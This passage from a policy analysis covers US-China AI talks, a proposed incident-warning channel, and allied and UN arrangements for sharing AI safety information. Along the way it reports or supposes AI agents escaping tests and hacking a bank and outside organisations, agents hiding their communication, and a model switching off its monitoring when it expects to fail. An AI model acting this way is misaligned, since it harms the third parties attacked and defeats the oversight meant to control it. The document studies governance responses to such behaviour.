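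The military promise is also much vaguer. Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and finally the launch of a major military operation. A drone that chose its own targets after a general had ordered an attack would break the first version but might satisfy the last. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. The two presidents also left it out of the peace declaration they issued with Russia's Vladimir Putin on 19 November. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarises the contents as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the limits of international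 courts and the danger of nuclear war. For now, the military promise rests on Bessent's word, whereas both governments put the Lima understanding in writing.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Neither government appears to have announced a session or published any result. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said that their meeting there would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met without announcing it, but that would be unusual. The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

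### How a warning would work

Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American laboratory and break into a Chinese bank. The laboratory would have to notice the escape, recognise the agents as its own and tell the US government. An American official would have to judge the incident serious enough to report, then message a Chinese counterpart, who would warn the bank.

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was slow to recognise the agents as its own. A warning would have come too late to stop the attack, though it could still have helped other developers.

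A late warning could also prevent retaliation. If a Chinese bank were attacked from American servers, Beijing might assume the US government was responsible. Bessent seems to have this kind of misunderstanding in mind. But a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway AI, so Beijing would have little reason to believe the warning without evidence. Washington could offer records of what the agents did, the addresses of the machines they used and proof that the laboratory had shut the agents down.

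Such evidence can reveal part of the US lead. Beijing would have learned from an honest warning about the Hugging Face agents, for example, that OpenAI had an unreleased model and roughly what it could do. A government may have to reveal more about its models to make its warning more believable.

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Requiring reports only when damage occurs would be simple and would reveal little, but it would leave out near misses, which other developers could learn from without anyone getting hurt. Requiring a report of every escape from a test environment would include near misses but could produce too many reports for the channel to handle. A sensible compromise might cover any AI system that acts without permission outside its developer's computers and could affect the other country.

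Governments have agreed on such definitions quickly before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they finished a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the United States and China signed. A country must report an accident at once if radiation could cross its borders and affect another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and, where it can, the likely cause. A country could more easily stay silent about a runaway AI, because nobody can be sure of detecting one from abroad, whereas Sweden detected Chernobyl's radiation before Moscow admitted to the accident.

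It is also not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union solved the staffing problem in 1987 by agreeing to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which operate around the clock and send notifications in agreed formats. Washington and Beijing have had telephone links for years, but these have not always worked in a crisis. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would need at least a duty to answer, a contact on each side who could give orders to companies, and some understanding about blame, because a government might otherwise hesitate to send a warning that the other could use against it in public.

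A warning channel between the two governments also depends on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own government. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, though those rules are not specific to AI.

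### The five proposed deliverables

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five goals for the two governments. It did not expect a treaty, so its list is a fairly modest standard. By early December, the governments had agreed to the first and part of the third.

| Proposed result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **A channel for urgent AI safety warnings** | Agreed, but with no public sign that it is operating |
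| **A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing** | None published |
| **A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting** | A dialogue with a date, but on risks and benefits in general |
| **A joint declaration that alignment and control research should be public** | None; Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices |
| **A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control and pacing** | None; Xi has spoken of human control, but not of pacing |

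The missing definition matters most because without it the governments can't agree on when to slow down, and the channel has no clear threshold. Beijing has a reason to help write the definition, since its own first condition for the talks was distinguishing security threats from ordinary competition. China had also suggested joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center wanted the working group to explore both ideas, with scientists, companies and safety groups taking part alongside officials.

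American officials had smaller ambitions. Reuters reported before the talks that they wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. The Center for American Progress thought self-policing was not enough after Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed in July that their internal models had hacked outside organisations.

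### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement protects the US lead mainly by what it leaves out. It does not limit compute or automated research, so American laboratories can continue at full speed. It does not let foreign inspectors into data centres or require anyone to share model weights or training methods. Because Greer kept export controls out of the talks, Washington could restrict China's access to overseas data centres in November without breaking any promise. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

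The omissions help China too. The September texts don't restrict distillation or the release of dangerous open-weight models, so Chinese developers can keep using some of the methods that have shortened the capability lead. The agreement therefore protects America's compute lead better than its capability lead.

Washington has also kept the option of offering China more chips later. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was building its own supply chain. His account is hard to reconcile with reports of orders for more than 2 million, unless many of those orders never went through. If he is right, China might not give up as much for more of these chips as Washington hopes.

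In the two-player game, a good incident channel might slightly lower the chance of catastrophe whether the countries race or pace. But it would not show either country whether the other was racing, and it would not punish cheating. If both countries are racing now, the September agreement gives neither a reason to stop.

### A first step, or only a telephone line?

Supporters value the agreement mostly for the habits it could create. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make the relationship more lastingly stable. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports a similarly positive response from Beijing.

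Sceptics doubt that the two governments want much more. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI important to global competition, which makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together. Other analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though modest steps might lead to closer ties. In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

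Supporters can take some encouragement from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban. But by then they had been negotiating about tests for nearly five years, and Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate about pacing. The sceptics are probably right about the near future, and the failure of the Geneva talks shows how easily a new dialogue can lapse.

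### Knowledge without authority, and authority without knowledge

Even if both presidents wanted to go further, their governments might struggle to do it. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where decision-makers lack technical knowledge and the people who understand frontier models best don't have the power to make decisions.

In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. But it can't stop a release, and it has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, although by July it was publishing evaluations of Chinese models again. The National Security Agency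 and the White House cyber office have far more influence, but they lack CAISI's regular contact with the labs and focus on only some dangers. The Energy Department is a partial exception, since its nuclear weapons experts have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Bessent has Trump's confidence, but he has only a small staff for the work, and the Treasury has little experience with AI.

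In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and security bodies have some responsibility for AI. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but it focuses mainly on online content and data. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, and neither the commerce ministry nor the foreign ministry can give orders to the security services or the army. Much of the technical knowledge is in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and laboratories formed in February 2025. Some members test models, but the network itself does not and has no authority over companies. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for CAISI.

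This gap would affect even a simple warning. If Washington reported that a laboratory's agents had found a hidden way to communicate, someone in Beijing would have to understand the technical details, and someone would have to make Chinese companies check their own systems. At present, these people would probably work in different institutions. Washington would have the same problem if the warning came from Beijing.

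Asia Society concludes that support from the two leaders without institutions to carry it out produces "a channel, not a process", which closely describes the September agreement. It expects the talks to take at least one or two years to produce a sturdier arrangement with technical exchanges, political oversight and small confidence-building measures. This work would begin with dangers both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would reach self-improving AI only in the most optimistic case. That schedule runs into 2027 or 2028, by which time the leading laboratories may have automated much of their research.

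## Should an arrangement begin with allies, with China or with everyone?

The United States could start without waiting for Beijing, either by agreeing on rules with its allies or by taking the subject to the United Nations, where every country has a seat. Governments have already set up bodies with each kind of membership, but none of them limits AI development.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Concrete result by December 2026 |
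|---|---|---|---|
| **International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science** | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Improve the science of testing AI | Guidance for outside evaluators |
| **Pax Silica** | 25 signatories by August, led by the US | Secure the supply chains behind AI | A declaration on protecting sensitive technology, with ten signatories |
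| **US-China dialogue** | The US and China | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | An agreement to set up an incident channel |
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts from all UN regions | Assess the evidence on AI | A first report |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All 193 member states | Discuss how to govern AI | A first session in Geneva |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** | 29 founding countries, led by China | Promote cooperation on AI and its governance | A founding agreement |

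*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A deal between the two would cover about 90% of that computing power. A deal between the United States and every country except China would cover about 85%, only 10 points more than the United States could cover alone. These shares seem to reflect where the machines are, so they differ from the compute lead, which depends on who uses them.

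### What allies can do together

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later they dropped "safety" from the name, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping records. If the auditors now entering American laboratories follow this advice, a British institute could compare their results with its own. But the guidance doesn't require any company to be tested.

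Allies can also work together on tests too sensitive to publish in full, as the British and American institutes did when they tested the hacking skills of China's Kimi K3. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would also "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Knight (2025), in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, argued that the United States needs allies to keep its lead because other countries' rules and standards affect whether people use American models.

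Pax Silica is more about protecting the US lead than about safety. It grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have signed, while Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. Companies in these places make most of the advanced chips, fast memory and lithography machines that AI depends on.

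On 15 November ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to protect sensitive technology from theft and illicit transfer. The signatories include India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as well as older US allies such as Britain and Japan, according to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026). They also plan working groups. The five proposed subjects include AI security and resilience, but also "pro-innovation policy frameworks", and do not include pacing, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026).

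In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and missing important countries such as Canada and Mexico, but still considers it well placed. Partners also can't be sure what they will get from it. Tanner and colleagues report that after Washington held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

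### What a two-country deal would miss

A deal between the United States and China would bind the countries whose companies set the pace of AI development. Werbach argues that the hard problems of AI oversight require the direct involvement of both countries, especially since the Trump administration has dismissed global governance.

But under a strict limit, the compute outside a US-China deal could matter a great deal. If both countries allowed 5% of their compute for frontier research, permitted research would use 4.5% of the total in the UN panel's sample. Machines in other countries make up about 10%, more than twice as much. The two governments could extend their limits to their own companies' work abroad, but foreign inspectors would still need permission to enter the buildings.

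Companies could also build more data centres in countries outside the agreement. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A deal meant to last longer than two years would therefore need the cooperation of countries like the Emirates, or control over the chips going there.

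Allies would also have political objections to a deal negotiated without them. It could restrict companies on their territory and leave them dependent on models they had no part in testing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes rapidly growing doubts about whether the US can be trusted, even among countries that still side with it by default.

### Why universal bodies settle on principles

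The UN's two bodies have the widest legitimacy and the least power. The scientific panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, warned in July that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear. Yet the chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought that would politicise the panel's work. That is sensible for a scientific body, but it leaves the decisions to governments.

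Those governments mostly want to build AI capacity rather than pace development. The Global Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. Nearly all of the 193 member states have no frontier developer to slow down, so they worry more about being left without AI. A universal pacing agreement would have to offer them access to the technology. The Dialogue may not last long enough to work this out, because its mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

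Smaller forums that include both the US and China have had similar results. In September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about pro-innovation policy and workforce development, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Countries with opposed interests can sign such a statement because it requires little of them.

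The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 29 founding members, only about 15% of the UN's membership. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among them. The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation, based in Shanghai, that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At its launch, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years.

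Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants noted that WAICO had no Western members and said it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models. WAICO could still become useful for pacing if China used it to bring its partners into an agreement that China had already made with the US.

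### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, make the fullest case for starting with allies. They want democracies to combine their land, electricity, capital and supply chains so that most of the world's AI compute stays in democratic countries. Members would speed up approval of one another's data centres, coordinate industrial policy on bottlenecks such as critical minerals, research safety and security together, and adopt common rules on transparency and incident reporting.

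Building data centres quickly is central to the plan. In the plan's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A democracy that cut its permit queues could therefore attract data centres without large subsidies.

The coalition could help with pacing. Common rules would stop a company from escaping an American limit by moving its research to another member country, and shared safety research would draw on more scientists without giving the results to China. The proposal's stated aim is to shift relative progress towards democracies without speeding up the whole buildout. But faster permits would speed up the buildout unless something else slowed it, and more compute in friendly countries would speed up a race if the coalition had no limit on research.

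Choosing the coalition's members is also difficult, because the most competitive country in the authors' own ranking, the United Arab Emirates, is not a democracy. Admitting the Emirates, as Pax Silica has, would make the coalition a group of countries aligned with Washington and weaken its claim to protect democratic values. If the coalition leaves them out, it loses one of the fastest places to build.

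### Would it harden rival blocs?

Beijing objects to the alliances that already exist. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) called the San Francisco Declaration "bloc-based maneuvering" that would raise costs and cut other countries off from China's market. In September China's foreign ministry had criticised "exclusive groupings" when a reporter asked about an American pilot project in Panama to check the origin and custody of cargo such as chips and critical minerals (Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026)). Such tracking could one day help both countries account for chips under a pacing arrangement, but Chinese officials are unlikely to see it that way while its main purpose is to secure an American-led supply chain.

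The complaint is less convincing because Beijing itself founded WAICO without any Western members. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes Pax Silica and WAICO as "two competing world orders".

Many countries would prefer to belong to both the American coalition and China's framework, and Kazakhstan does. Washington has considered making that harder. ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned that countries joining China's framework would probably be shut out of the American coalition.

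Forming a bloc has not stopped the US and China from talking. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen four days after the San Francisco Declaration. The greater danger is that a coalition would make American concessions harder to deliver. If the US offered to relax controls on chipmaking equipment in return for limits on Chinese research, it would need the Netherlands and Japan to agree, because their companies make much of it. Allies that had joined to contain China might refuse.

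This objection applies mainly to Pax Silica and the proposed coalition. The International Network tests models and publishes methods, and it could let Chinese institutes join some of its work without weakening any export control.

### A different layer for each kind of information

Governments can include different countries in different arrangements. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their technology controls through a committee called CoCom, the United States negotiated missile limits with Moscow alone, and nearly every country eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could similarly share different kinds of AI safety information with different groups of countries, because some kinds reveal much more about capabilities than others.

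| Layer | What its members would receive | Body that could handle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies** | Detailed results of dangerous-capability tests, including on unreleased models | A few institutes from the International Network |
| **China** | Incident warnings, and test methods without hazardous details | The US-China dialogue and its incident channel |
| **Everyone** | General findings about what goes wrong and which precautions work | The UN scientific panel |

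IFP comes closest to proposing the first two layers together. It recommends that national AI institutes work jointly on guidelines for automated AI research and on verification, and that the US prepare guidelines and verification with China as well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would limit joint research to democracies. Canada's AI safety institute suggests separating the layers through "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold material such as data on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also wanted to distinguish what developers tell the public from what they tell institutions and evaluators.

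The allied layer should be small, because each additional member raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 4% with two members, 18% with the Network's ten and 40% with Pax Silica's 25. The most sensitive results might go only to the institute that ran the test and one or two partners, while the rest of the Network receives a summary.

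Test methods are already shared more widely than the table implies. The Network published its guidance, including its advice on getting the best performance out of a model, so Chinese evaluators can read it. The China layer would add an agreement to use the same methods, so that each country could interpret the other's results. The Chinese partner could be the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that launched an initiative in July inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks.

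### Passing a warning from one layer to the next

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute finds that an unreleased American model switches off its monitoring when it expects to fail a task. The institute would send the full results to the developer and to CAISI. The US government could then describe the behaviour to China and explain how to look for it, without revealing the model's scores or how it was trained. Months later, the UN panel could report that several developers had seen the problem and explain which precautions had helped.

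At each step somebody has to remove details and somebody has to approve the release. Intelligence services usually require a partner to get the originator's consent before passing information on. The same rule would suit test results, since a British institute would soon lose access to American models if it shared their secrets freely. But when the danger is urgent, consent should have a deadline so that a company can't delay a warning to protect its reputation.

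Warnings from China also need to reach US allies. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese company's AI agents had escaped and might be attacking German banks, Washington would have to know whether it could tell Berlin. The two governments could settle this when they write the rules for the incident channel, for example by allowing either one to warn any country in immediate danger. Common definitions of AI incidents would help governments pass on such warnings quickly. New York and California have already coordinated theirs, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a classification of AI incidents that other governments could use.

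The UN panel is too slow for urgent news. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, after the panel had presented its first report, and the next annual report is due for the session in May 2027. The panel estimates that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly 3 to 6 times in the ten months between the disclosure and that session. The panel plans shorter briefs in the meantime, but these will cover the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work.

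General findings can still influence Beijing. Participants in the same discussion noted that international scientific reports on AI safety and Chinese AI law both use the risk categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Chinese officials may adopt such findings more easily from a body with Chinese members than from an American company.

### Limits need a different order from information

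Allies can begin sharing test results now, because they already have the institutes and much of the trust. A limit on frontier research has to start with the United States and China, since a limit among allies alone would leave China free to continue. The UN can't replace an agreement between the two countries. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

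The Non-Proliferation Treaty developed in roughly this order. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including stronger promises of help with peaceful nuclear energy and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. An AI agreement could likewise offer other countries access to useful models in return for accepting inspectors and refusing to host forbidden research.

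Some allies would have to join earlier, so that they had a say before the United States and China fixed a ratio of compute. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control so much of the supply of advanced chips that Washington could hardly promise China a particular ratio without them. Most other countries could join once there was a draft to negotiate.
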